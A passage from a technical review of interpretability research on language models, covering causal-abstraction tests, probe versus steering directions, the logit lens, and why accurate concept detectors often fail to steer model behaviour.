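The two groups agree about the residual stream, where the learned direction changed the answer in 74.8% of cases in one study and 70% in the other. Everything that earlier layers contribute at a token position must pass through the residual stream, so Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows this advice and chooses subspaces that are nearly independent instead of those with the largest patching effect, which should make combinations of unrelated directions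 less likely.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Distributed alignment search usually allows only rotations of the activation, which are linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that we learn almost nothing about the network from this kind of test if the map is unrestricted, even though nonlinear maps seem natural when a network encodes a variable nonlinearly.

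The test comes from causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. An invertible map φ turns an activation into a new list of variables, one of which is supposed to match a step in the algorithm. The researcher replaces that variable with its value from another input, uses the inverse of φ to turn the list back into an activation, and runs the rest of the network. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement.

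The theorem states that a map with a perfect score exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
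5. The network solves the task.

These are mild assumptions. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice.

Such a map should exist because, by the second assumption, an activation identifies its input, so φ can give every input unique values. After the replacement, the list combines a value from one input with the remaining values from another, and no real input has that combination. The inverse of φ can therefore send it to any activation, including one that produces the required output, which means the map can work like a lookup table that contains the answers.

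Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can also be learned. They tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the task with two names. Nonlinear maps matched an algorithm for the task almost perfectly in untrained, randomly initialised models of every size. They also matched it in the two smallest models after training, although those models still couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because they violate its fifth assumption.

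However, the maps scored low when the test sentences used names that were not in their training data, so they had probably learned about particular names rather than a general rule. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear maps' scores rose with the model's own accuracy as the model trained, and tracked it more closely than the nonlinear maps' scores did.

Choosing a linear map assumes that the network encodes the variable linearly, so the map may miss a variable that the network uses. A flexible enough map, however, can find a variable that the network doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the nonlinear representation dilemma. Researchers have long faced the same problem when choosing how expressive a probe should be.

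The restriction to linear maps may not have mattered much in practice so far. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a nonlinearly encoded variable in this causal sense, though small recurrent networks do.

### Linear maps can invent variables too

Linear maps can also mislead, according to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). Suppose one direction separates two groups of inputs and another direction changes the output. The paper proves that if the groups are far enough apart, an invertible linear map can link the two directions even if the network does not connect them. The network then appears to use the difference between the groups to choose its output. The toy network's illusion is a special case in which the first direction has no effect on the output.

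They demonstrated this with a rule that no competent model of English should follow, in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. In Pythia-1B, they found a map under which swapping the subject's gender changed whether the verb was singular or plural.

Two-digit addition is a more plausible example. Llama-3.1-8B gets these sums right 99.1% of the time, and it might do so by computing whether to carry a one. Rotations alone had failed to find a variable for the carry, but a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates found one. Patching that variable changed the answer by ten, as the hypothesis predicts.

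But within those two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while a perpendicular direction changed the answer. The researchers could also link the first direction to changes other than ten, which carrying a one would never produce.

### Testing by removal

Adding or patching a direction shows that it can change the output, while removing it tests whether the network relies on it. In the addition example, removing both coordinates reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions gave an average accuracy of 99.12% over ten trials. The model hardly relied on the supposed carry variable, but this result is not conclusive because other parts of a network sometimes compensate for what an edit removes.

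The result of a removal test depends on what the researcher removes. In the toy network, projecting out the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 turns (x, 0, x) into (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is always zero. This happens because the projection switches on the second unit, which was zero, so the test wrongly suggests that the network uses the illusory direction. Removing the first two units entirely leaves (0, 0, x), and the output is still x. A removal test should therefore cover the detecting and steering parts separately as well as together.

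A nonlinear edit can leave a concept in place but undetectable by any linear probe, so the probes used to evaluate an edit should include several function classes. They should be trained on data not used to make the edit, and it helps to train some on unedited activations and others on edited ones.

A random direction is a good control for the general damage an edit does, but a weak one for a direction found by optimisation. A search for large effects should beat a random choice even when the network has learned nothing relevant. A fairer comparison is to run the same search after replacing trained weights with random ones. Makelov and colleagues' search still succeeded when only the feed-forward block was random, and Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps succeeded on entirely random networks.

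## When does moving along a detected direction change the output?

An edit changes behaviour only through the layers after it, and those layers may respond very differently to two directions that detect a concept equally well. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the language model Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The difference in means, δ, separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, but adding δ made the model refuse less often and fabricate more answers. For another behaviour, wrapping data in code formatting, a single direction both detected the behaviour and, when added, stopped it every time.

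### From a push to a probability

For a small push, we can calculate the effect of the remaining layers. Let z be the list of scores that the network gives to every possible next token, and p the probabilities that the softmax function makes from them:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The Jacobian J is a matrix that contains the rate at which each token's score changes with each coordinate of the activation h. Adding a small vector v to h therefore changes the scores by approximately Jv. Differentiating the softmax gives the change in each probability:

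$$\Delta p_y \approx p_y\Big[(Jv)_y - \sum_k p_k (Jv)_k\Big]$$

The sum is the average change in score, weighted by probability. A token becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than this average.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure a concept by the total probability P of a list of tokens that express it. For refusal, the list might include "cannot" and "won't". Let r be 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others. Adding up the changes for the listed tokens gives a covariance, which is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation:

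$$\Delta P \approx \mathrm{Cov}_p(r, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

The subscript p means that each token counts in proportion to its probability. Shafran and Geva name the three factors as follows:

- Capacity, σₚ(Jv), measures how unevenly the push changes the token scores. If it is zero, the output does not respond to this direction.
- Responsiveness, σₚ(r), measures how easily the concept's probability can change in this context. It equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is largest when P is one half and close to zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain.
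- Alignment, Corrₚ(r, Jv), measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over the others. It runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the push suppresses the concept.

The same formula applies to later tokens if J describes how their scores depend on h. The effects at different positions then add up.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only the tokens "cannot", "sure" and "here", and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The concept is refusal, and its token list contains only "cannot". The activation has four coordinates, and the table shows how the scores change per unit of a small push along each one.

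| Coordinate | Change in scores for "cannot", "sure", "here" | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.40 | undefined | 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, −1 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.08 |

Coordinate 2 raises every score equally, so the probabilities do not change. Coordinate 3 has the largest capacity, but it only shifts probability between "sure" and "here". Coordinate 4 raises the score of "cannot" but makes refusal less likely, because it raises the score of "sure" more. Any of the four coordinates could be an excellent probe, since the calculation does not involve how the activations of the two classes differ.

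In a context where "cannot" has a probability of only 0.01 and the other tokens share the rest equally, pushing coordinate 1 has an effect of 0.01 instead of 0.16. Responsiveness falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and so does capacity, because a direction that changes the score of only one unlikely token hardly changes the output. The three factors measure different things, but they are not independent.

### How few directions matter

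Shafran and Geva tested these ideas on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths in each. They chose 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographical locations. Another language model completed 304 sentence openings, once neutrally and once for each concept, expressing that concept.

To study capacity, they used the matrix

$$G = J^{\top}FJ, \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}$$

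The squared capacity of a direction v is vᵀGv. For a small push αv, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about (α²/2)vᵀGv. In a test of 64 random directions at 14 strengths, the observed divergence closely followed this approximation.

Shafran and Geva count the directions that matter with (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. This count equals k if the output responds equally to k perpendicular directions and to no others. Depending on the model, the median was between 23 and 47 directions, or roughly 1% of the dimensions. It was lower in early layers (8 to 13) and higher in late ones (37 to 97).

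Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, had already derived the same matrix and found a similar concentration. They counted differently and got medians of 18 to 131 directions out of 768 in the small model GPT-2, and three to six out of 4,096 in two larger models. The larger models' figures come from an approximation that keeps only 50 directions, so they may be too low.

Detected directions had surprisingly little capacity, given this sensitivity. At equal length, linear probes had 38% more capacity than random directions, and δ had 90% more than random directions and 26% more than the probes. If the output responded equally to 25 of Gemma's 3,584 dimensions and not at all to the rest, a direction inside those 25 would have about 12 times the capacity of a typical random one. By this standard, even δ lies mostly outside the part of the space that affects the output.

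Greater capacity may not fully explain why δ steers better than a probe, because a larger push can make up for low capacity. If two small pushes change the same prediction by the same divergence, strength times capacity is equal for both, and any difference in their effect on the concept comes from alignment. Sadeghi and Becker matched the divergence on neutral sentences and still found that directions closer to δ steered better. So δ probably has better alignment too, although capacity may differ between neutral sentences and the steering prompts.

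### What the context allows

Shafran and Geva measured which tokens gain probability when a model is steered. At strengths that kept the text mostly fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions produced the same pattern, so it is mainly the context, not the choice of vector, that limits which tokens steering can make more likely.

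This limit still leaves plenty of room to change what a sentence says, since 2.5% of Llama-3.1's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens. But it suggests that steering mostly chooses among continuations that were already plausible under the model.

Alignment depends on context even more directly. Shafran and Geva calculated the best direction for a concept separately at each activation:

$$v^{*} \propto (G+\lambda I)^{-1}J^{\top}F\,r$$

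Here JᵀFr is the gradient of the concept's probability, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse of G reduces movement along directions that change the output a lot for other reasons. v* has the same form as the discriminant direction, but it discounts directions to which the output is sensitive rather than directions in which the data vary.

In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different contexts were nearly perpendicular. They became more similar in later layers, but in most of the models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. The best direction from one context, when used in a second, had less than 10% of the alignment of the second context's own best direction in early layers, and at most 40% in later ones.

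These results count against relying on a single fixed vector, however a researcher finds it. A fixed vector may still work, because it can be moderately aligned in many contexts without being the best direction in any of them, but its effect will vary from input to input. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) found a practical sign of this in *RealControlBench*, where gains from steering models to reason better on one set of problems did not consistently carry over to others.

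Wang and colleagues recalculate the direction as the activation moves instead of using a fixed vector. They choose the direction that changes a concept's score by a set amount while disturbing the overall prediction as little as possible. They tested this on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs". For the same change in the verb, steering with δ typically disturbed other tokens 1.4 times as much as their method did in GPT-2, 2.2 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 1.8 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers. In the deepest layers tested, using G was no longer significantly better than following the gradient alone.

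### When one factor is low

Shafran and Geva then measured how much a low value of each factor reduces the effect on the output. They took 16,000 passages of web text and added the δ of each concept at one of the last eight token positions. They compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor, which gives eight combinations of high and low values.

Steering promoted the concept most when all three factors were high. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that adding a concept's own δ suppressed the concept. With all three factors low, the effect was nearly zero.

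For small pushes, the effect is the product of the three factors, so by arithmetic alone it has to be small when one of them is close to zero. The experiment shows that the formula still describes real interventions and that low values are common. Between 26% and 31% of the cases in the comparison had exactly one low factor.

A test on generated text is more convincing because it does not measure success with the token list. At each step, Shafran and Geva calculated the product of the factors for every earlier position and steered only the quarter of positions with the highest values. A judge model rated the text for fluency and for the presence of the concept. Steering these positions improved the combined score in 19 of 20 settings, by 44% on average, compared with steering the same number of random positions. Steering the quarter with the lowest values reduced the score by 15.5%.

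The best position to push is sometimes earlier than the final one. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final position had the highest capacity for the "green" direction, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green", seven positions earlier. According to the formula, a push at that word raises the probability of answering "green" 3.2 times as much as a push at the final position.

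*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports an even sharper dependence on position in a version of the language model GLM that can process images. Adding a "cat" direction derived from the Jacobian at the positions of a dog picture made "cat" score higher than "dog" in 22 to 24 of 24 cases. Adding it at the positions of the question never did, and a class-mean difference of the same size did so in at most one case. The method also failed almost completely in three smaller models, although they identified the animals correctly.

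### Causal probes

If ordinary probes rely partly on directions that the output ignores, a probe without access to those directions should steer better. Shafran and Geva call such a detector a causal probe and build it as follows:

1. For each concept and layer, calculate G at many activations from the training texts, for the next token and up to seven later ones, and average the results.
2. Find the r directions with the largest eigenvalues. These span the subspace with the highest average capacity.
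3. Train a logistic probe to detect the concept, and after every training step project its weights back onto this subspace.
4. Scale the final weights to length 1 and use them for both detection and steering.

With r = 128, or 3–4% of the dimensions, causal probes had a median detection accuracy of 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes. Causal probes had higher median steering scores than ordinary probes, by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Most of the gain came from text that expressed the concept more clearly, while fluency changed little.

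This is good evidence that a probe can give up many of its directions and still detect the concept. It is weaker evidence that higher capacity caused the better steering. Shafran and Geva chose the best of 14 steering strengths for each method, so a stronger push could have compensated for an ordinary probe's low capacity. Pushing hard along directions with little effect may do damage that the formula does not capture, or the restriction may also have improved alignment. Comparing these results with probes confined to 128 random directions would help show how much of the gain comes from choosing high-capacity ones.

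Causal probes also often steered only about as well as δ, which requires neither a Jacobian nor training, so they are most useful to someone who wants one vector for both detection and steering. A causal probe is still a fixed vector, chosen from a subspace averaged over contexts, so it doesn't help in contexts where the concept is unresponsive or the best direction is different.

### Larger pushes and concepts without a word list

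The formula describes the slope at the starting point, but steering often moves far from that point. In the three-token example, the formula predicts that pushing coordinate 1 by 6 raises the probability of refusal to 1.16, but a probability can't exceed 1, and the true value is 0.99.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived how larger strengths change token probabilities in a simplified language model and checked the predictions on eleven real ones. As the strength of δ increases, the total probability of the concept's tokens follows an S-shaped curve. Most individual tokens become more likely at first, then less likely as the probability concentrates on a few others. The peak comes at a different strength in each context, so the best strength also depends on the prompt.

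Real networks can also respond abruptly. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved an activation from its value for one prompt to its value for an unrelated one. The output barely changed near either end but changed sharply somewhere in between. A slope measured near either end doesn't predict that sharp change. They saw this in several model families, though Gemma was an exception.

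The calculated direction may be more reliable than the calculated size of the effect. In a small artificial model, Wang and colleagues took steps at least 80 times longer than their theory guarantees to be safe, and the calculated direction still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.997 with the best possible one.

The token lists are a more basic limit. Shafran and Geva included every token that appeared in a concept's training examples but in none of the 243 neutral ones. Such a list will contain some words that have little to do with the concept but happened not to appear in the neutral examples. Many abstract concepts also have no vocabulary of their own. A model can deceive someone with the same words it uses to tell the truth, so a push towards deception might have a large effect that no word list would detect.

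The Jacobian also has to be recomputed for each activation, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. The logit lens is an approximation that takes much less. It applies the model's output matrix directly to an intermediate activation, skipping the remaining layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* uses the logit lens to predict which concepts can be steered.

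## Does probe accuracy predict where steering works?

Researchers often choose where in a network to add a steering vector by training a probe at each candidate location and editing where the probe is most accurate. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this method for truthfulness. Choosing locations this way made a large difference for one kind of edit but almost none for another.

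### Probed heads and random heads

Wang and Veitch repeated the setup of *Inference-Time Intervention* on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads that each output 128 numbers. They trained a logistic probe on every head to tell true answers from false ones and kept the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They added the difference in means, δ, at each of these heads, scaled by how much the activations vary along it. Judge models then scored the answers for truth and informativeness, and the main measure was the product of the two average scores.

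As a control, they drew 16 heads at random, calculated the vectors in the same way, and repeated this 16 times. Editing the heads selected by probing worked far better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like strong evidence that probing had located where the model represents truthfulness.

They then replaced the simple edit with an optimised one. If o is the list of outputs from all heads in a layer, the new edit is

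$$o \;\to\; o + (a\cdot o)\,b$$

Training adjusts a and b to make true answers more likely than false ones, and b is zero outside the selected heads. At the probed heads, this edit worked about as well as one trained the same way with no restriction on b. But it often worked just as well at the random heads, including the same sets that had failed before. Of 24 edits optimised at single heads drawn at random, five matched the unrestricted edit, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

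The probed heads did better in the first comparison because Wang and Veitch had chosen the heads and calculated the edit from the same activations. At a head where the probe does badly, the class means nearly coincide, so the estimate of their difference, δ, is mostly error. Suppose each of the 128 coordinates has variance 1 within a class and the researcher averages 1,000 examples per class. The error in the estimate then typically has length 0.5. If the true δ has length 1, the cosine between the estimate and the true δ is about 0.89, but if the true δ has length 0.1, the cosine is only about 0.19. High probe accuracy marked the heads where δ was easy to estimate, which are not necessarily the heads that matter most for truthfulness.

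The argument about single heads has a gap. The restriction applies to b but not to a, so the strength of an edit at one random head can depend on every head in the same layer, including any that track truthfulness. The experiment therefore shows that a successful edit can write to a single head, but not that it can rely on information from that head alone. The main conclusion still holds, because a successful edit at a head is poor evidence that the head represents the concept.

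Probing can still help in choosing where to add δ, by ruling out heads where δ would be noise. But this doesn't always work. In the small arithmetic model studied in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, heads with well-separated classes were no better for steering than random heads.

### Choosing a layer

When the edit goes into the residual stream, the choice is between layers. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) compared layers for probing and steering emotion in three models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes trained on sound or images and tested on text did best at the last of the 28 layers. Adding a vector for joy at that layer raised the probability of joy, as measured by a separate classifier on the model's text, by only 0.02, the same as adding a random vector. Adding such vectors at four layers between the 10th and the 22nd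 raised it by 0.55.

The reported 26-fold difference comes partly from editing four layers instead of one. Editing layer 18 alone produced a rise of 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. The last layer is also an extreme choice, because no later layer can respond to the edit. Across the three models, the best layers for steering lay between 48% and 74% of the way through the network, while the best layers for probing ranged from 29% to 100%. Three models are too few to establish this pattern as a rule.

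An appendix to *Stories in Space* (2026) describes a similar failure at an earlier layer. The researchers steered with probe weights at a single layer where probe accuracy was near its peak, and the model's behaviour did not change. Probes at later layers showed the effect fading after a few layers. When they steered a range of layers instead, the effect lasted to the output. They suggest that the model repairs the change. Later probes and layers may instead depend on different directions, so that the added vector remains in the residual stream but no longer affects them.

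Probe accuracy sometimes identifies a good layer for steering. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested this in speech models. For speaker age in HuBERT, the rank correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering with class means was 0.64, and probe accuracy peaked at layer 13 and steering benefit at layer 12. For speaker sex or gender in Whisper, the correlation was 0.004, and the peaks were at layers 9 and 23. The probe results alone do not show which of these cases applies.

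A probe can also do so well everywhere that it gives no ranking. In the experiment by Galeone and colleagues on invented entities, linear probes had an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onwards in a model with 26 layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports that logistic regression exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, for all five of its main families of prompts, although adding δ at early layers did nothing. The cost of choosing the layer with the most accurate probe varied:

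- For completing sequences such as days of the week, the probability of the target answer rose by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.
- For geography it rose by 0.034, compared with 0.084.
- For arithmetic it rose by 0.113, compared with 0.130.

The 93% probe accuracy may be close to the baseline. For steering, the study split each family's prompts into those with one target answer and all the others. If the probes learned the same split, always guessing "other" would score 88% for arithmetic, 90% for geography and 98% for sequences. Accuracy this close to the baseline would be a poor way to rank layers even if steering did depend on decodability.

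### Reading answers through the model's own output

The study proposes the logit lens as a better guide to where steering works. Lens accuracy is the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct answer first at a given layer, and measuring it requires no training.

The main test used 24 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as "Europe" or "Asia". For each family, the study compared the highest lens accuracy at any layer with the largest increase in the target answer's probability from adding δ. The rank correlation ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five language models. When computed across the layers of a single model for one concept at a time, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.92.

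There is good reason to expect probe accuracy to predict where steering works. Near the end of a network, little remains except the output matrix, so δ will promote an answer if that matrix maps δ to a high score for it. Lens accuracy is thus a rough substitute for what Shafran and Geva call alignment, and it doesn't require computing a Jacobian. In one demonstration from the study, steering Gemma-2-2B from London towards Paris at layer 22, where some answers were readable with the lens, made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris". The same edit at the middle layer, where lens accuracy was zero, changed nothing.

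But the correlations are high partly because many of the 24 concepts had a lens accuracy near zero and could not be steered at all. Among the 9 to 14 concepts in each model with a lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only 0.50 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 in Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. In a set of families that varied more in prompt format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18.

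The layer results have a similar weakness, since lens accuracy and steering both improve with depth. Across all layers and the five main families, the rank correlation between them was 0.78, and the partial correlation controlling for depth was 0.51. A rule based on depth alone also worked well. Always steering at the second-to-last layer gave at least 99% of the best possible effect for three families, 92% for arithmetic and 79% for geography. Choosing the layer by lens accuracy gave over 99% for all five, but only after the study excluded the final layer. With that layer included, choosing by lens accuracy meant steering there for geography, which gave 0.1% of the best effect.

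The length of δ may also matter. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 112.5 for continents but 2.4 for natural versus artificial things. Lens accuracy may therefore predict both how large δ is and how well it aligns with the output.

### Does the gap show nonlinear encoding?

At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, the study's nonlinear probe, a small neural network followed by the output matrix, identified the right answer more than 70% of the time in all five main families, while the plain lens never did. The study calls this difference in accuracy the probe gap and takes a large gap as a sign that the network encodes the concept nonlinearly. On this reading, adding δ fails because a linear edit can't use a nonlinear encoding, and a nonlinear method might succeed.

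However, the neural network is trained and nonlinear, while the plain lens is fixed and linear. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, the concept is the sign of the second, and the output matrix uses only the first. The encoding is linear, and a trained linear probe and a trained neural network would both succeed completely, but the plain lens would fail completely.

Trained linear probes did succeed at every layer in the study, which points towards the simpler explanation, though not conclusively. Besides the doubt about their baseline, the probes had an easier task, since they apparently only had to separate two groups of prompts, while the neural network had to pick the right token out of about 256,000.

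The tuned lens gives a fairer comparison. It learns an affine correction for each layer and then applies the output matrix, so it also has to identify the token. For geography at layer 22, it raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.70, so an affine readout could recover much of what the plain lens missed there. In general, the tuned lens detected answers two to five layers earlier than the plain lens but still later than the neural network. The study concludes that the remaining gap is nonlinear.

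Even this comparison is unequal, because the two readouts had different training data. The tuned lens learned from 100 million tokens of web text, while the neural network learned from the correct answers to the same families of prompts it was tested on. The network may also have learned part of the task itself, such as that Thursday follows Wednesday, which could explain why it completed more than half of the sequences correctly at layer 1. Separating the effect of training from that of function class would require training an affine readout on the same prompts and answers as the neural network.

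Until then, the probe gap shows only that the information is not yet in a form the output matrix can use. If the concept is encoded linearly but in a direction that doesn't affect the output, a different vector might work. If it is encoded nonlinearly, the edit may have to depend on the input.

The tuned lens was also a worse guide to steering than the plain lens, although it reads activations better. Steering at the layers where the tuned lens was most accurate gave 8%, −2%, 47% and 88% of the best possible effect in four families, while steering at the plain lens's most accurate layers gave at least 99.7% in all four. Training a readout can make it better at extracting a concept but less similar to what the rest of the network does with the activation.

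### Steering where the lens reads nothing

*Steerable but Not Decodable* tested the hypothesis that steering fails where the logit lens fails, and found the opposite. It used function vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. Each vector is the mean activation after 15 correct examples of the task minus the mean after 15 incorrect ones. The study covered 12 tasks in six models. Steering counted as successful if accuracy was above 10%, and the lens counted as successful if the right answer was in its top ten more than 10% of the time.

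Steering and the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations and both failed in one. In 10 combinations, steering worked although the answer could not be decoded with the lens at any layer. In only three, the lens succeeded and steering failed. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was largest for capitals. Adding the vector at layer 4 gave the right answer 88% of the time, but the right answer was in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of the prompts at any layer.

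Some of this gap may come from the scoring. The lens was scored only on the next token, while steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a short continuation. The lens also read unsteered activations. At the last layer its output is the model's own prediction, so a low score there shows that the unsteered model was not about to give the answer, but doesn't show that it lacked the information.

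These results conflict with *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* less than they seem to, because the two kinds of vector affect the model differently. In that paper, δ separates one answer from the others and works by promoting that answer, mostly in late layers. A function vector selects a task, and later layers then compute the answer. Function vectors worked best in early layers (2 to 8), and passing them through the output matrix mostly produced meaningless tokens, even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. The logit lens is therefore reasonably good at predicting where late edits that promote a particular word will work, but poor at predicting this for early edits that start a computation.

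The model's accuracy without steering was a more useful predictor in this study. Across tasks, it correlated with steering accuracy at 0.73 to 0.87 in the six models. This suggests that function vectors mostly bring out abilities a model already has.

### A perfect detector that steers the wrong way

Galeone and colleagues found that adding their perfect detector, δ, made Gemma 2-2B-it fabricate more answers. To explain this, they compared detection directions with a refusal direction. They built the refusal direction from the output matrix by subtracting the average vector for words like "Yes" from the average for words like "cannot".

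Two directions detected invented entities almost perfectly but had low cosines with the refusal direction: 0.12 for a detector built from the output matrix and −0.06 for δ. Random directions in a space of this size typically have cosines of about ±0.02. The two detectors had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single "detection direction."

The output gives some idea of what went wrong. When the question was about "Norlandia", the logit lens showed that the model, near the end of the network, predicted "Nor", the start of the name, with about 99% probability. This prediction came mostly from copying the name, and removing the detection signal barely changed it. The detection direction also slightly suppressed words such as "fictional" and promoted "The", which often begins a confident answer.

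Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle between the detection and control directions predicts if steering will work, and found that it does not. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four of their instruction-tuned models, yet Llama-3.2-1B refused every question about an invented entity while Gemma 2-2B answered about 70% of them. They could also switch off code formatting every time, even though a detector built from activations was nearly perpendicular to the direction that worked.

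They suggest testing instead whether the direction that steers also detects. The successful formatting direction had an AUROC near 1, while the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The idea is sensible, but it is based on two behaviours, and the test first requires finding a direction that steers.

They also tried rotating their detection direction 15° towards refusal. On new questions, steering with the rotated direction raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions. But they compared this only with no steering, and the rotation itself may have contributed little. In their preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated direction produced 17 refusals and the rotated one 18.

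### Errors that a vector does not correct

Steering a model to refuse is a simpler goal than steering it to answer correctly. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied lapses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions, defined as wrong answers to questions the model gets right in at least 60% of attempts. A linear probe distinguished lapses from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Distinguishing lapses from other errors was harder, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% from always guessing the more common kind.

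Liu tried 29 versions of fixed linear steering on 1,273 test questions, varying the vector, layer and strength, and none reliably improved accuracy. The edits were strong enough to change many answers, between 38% and 56% in the three versions Liu examined in detail. Adding a vector that pointed from incorrect answers in general towards correct ones lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. The probe's confidence also did not predict which questions steering would help, as its correlation with the effect of steering on each question was −0.002.

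Liu's explanation is that the direction for lapses overlaps with directions the model needs for answering. About 88% of the lapse vector was shared with the general difference between correct and incorrect answers, whereas a refusal vector, which did steer the model, shared almost none. Projecting out the lapse direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while projecting out random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The share of a vector that is specific to a behaviour might therefore predict whether steering works, but the evidence so far is one success and one failure.

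Timing may matter just as much. The probe read the last token of a finished answer. A similar probe applied at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, was right only 54.4% of the time (chance is 50%). The signal therefore develops as the model reasons and may be a result of the mistake instead of its cause. That makes it useful for deciding which answers to trust. When Liu discarded the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence from a correctness probe, accuracy on the rest was 5.5 points higher.

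A small neural network trained to edit the activations did better than the fixed vectors. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This is only weak evidence that the function class of the edit matters, because a p-value of 0.025 is unremarkable when a study tests about thirty edits.

Steering can fail because the researcher built the vector badly or because no single vector would work. To distinguish these causes, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* trained a four-layer model with 3 million parameters to solve puzzles in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target, backtracking after dead ends. Linear probes for whether the final answer would be correct had an AUROC above chance early in the solution and about 0.94 by the end.

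The researchers then steered with probe weights, with δ and, as a control, with a vector optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. If only the optimised vector had worked, the fault would have been in how the other vectors were built, but it did no better than they did. In the comparison of attention heads, no method corrected more than 5 answers out of 256. Two settings corrected 5, but one also spoiled 3 other answers and the other spoiled 4. Steering more often mainly did more damage.

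This favours the view that additive steering itself is the limit. That may be because each puzzle needs different calculations, which one fixed vector can't supply. At best, a vector could encourage better habits, such as reflection, and the paper cites earlier studies that improved accuracy this way.

However, the control has a flaw. The optimisation made a correct final answer more likely after the model's original working, but in the test the steered model wrote its own working from the point of the edit. A vector could therefore do very well in the optimisation and still be useless in the test. A stronger control would optimise the vector for success in newly generated solutions.

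### When separation does predict reliability

The most encouraging results for detection come from Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a language model's personality and behaviour. For each question, they recorded Llama-2-7B-chat's activation at an answer that showed the behaviour and at one that did not. They then added δ, the average difference between the two activations, at layer 13. Steering helped on average, but about a third of answers moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across data sets.

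Two measurements on the training data predicted both the average effect and the share of answers that moved the wrong way. One is directional agreement, the cosine between each question's own difference and δ. The other is how well the two classes separate along δ, measured by

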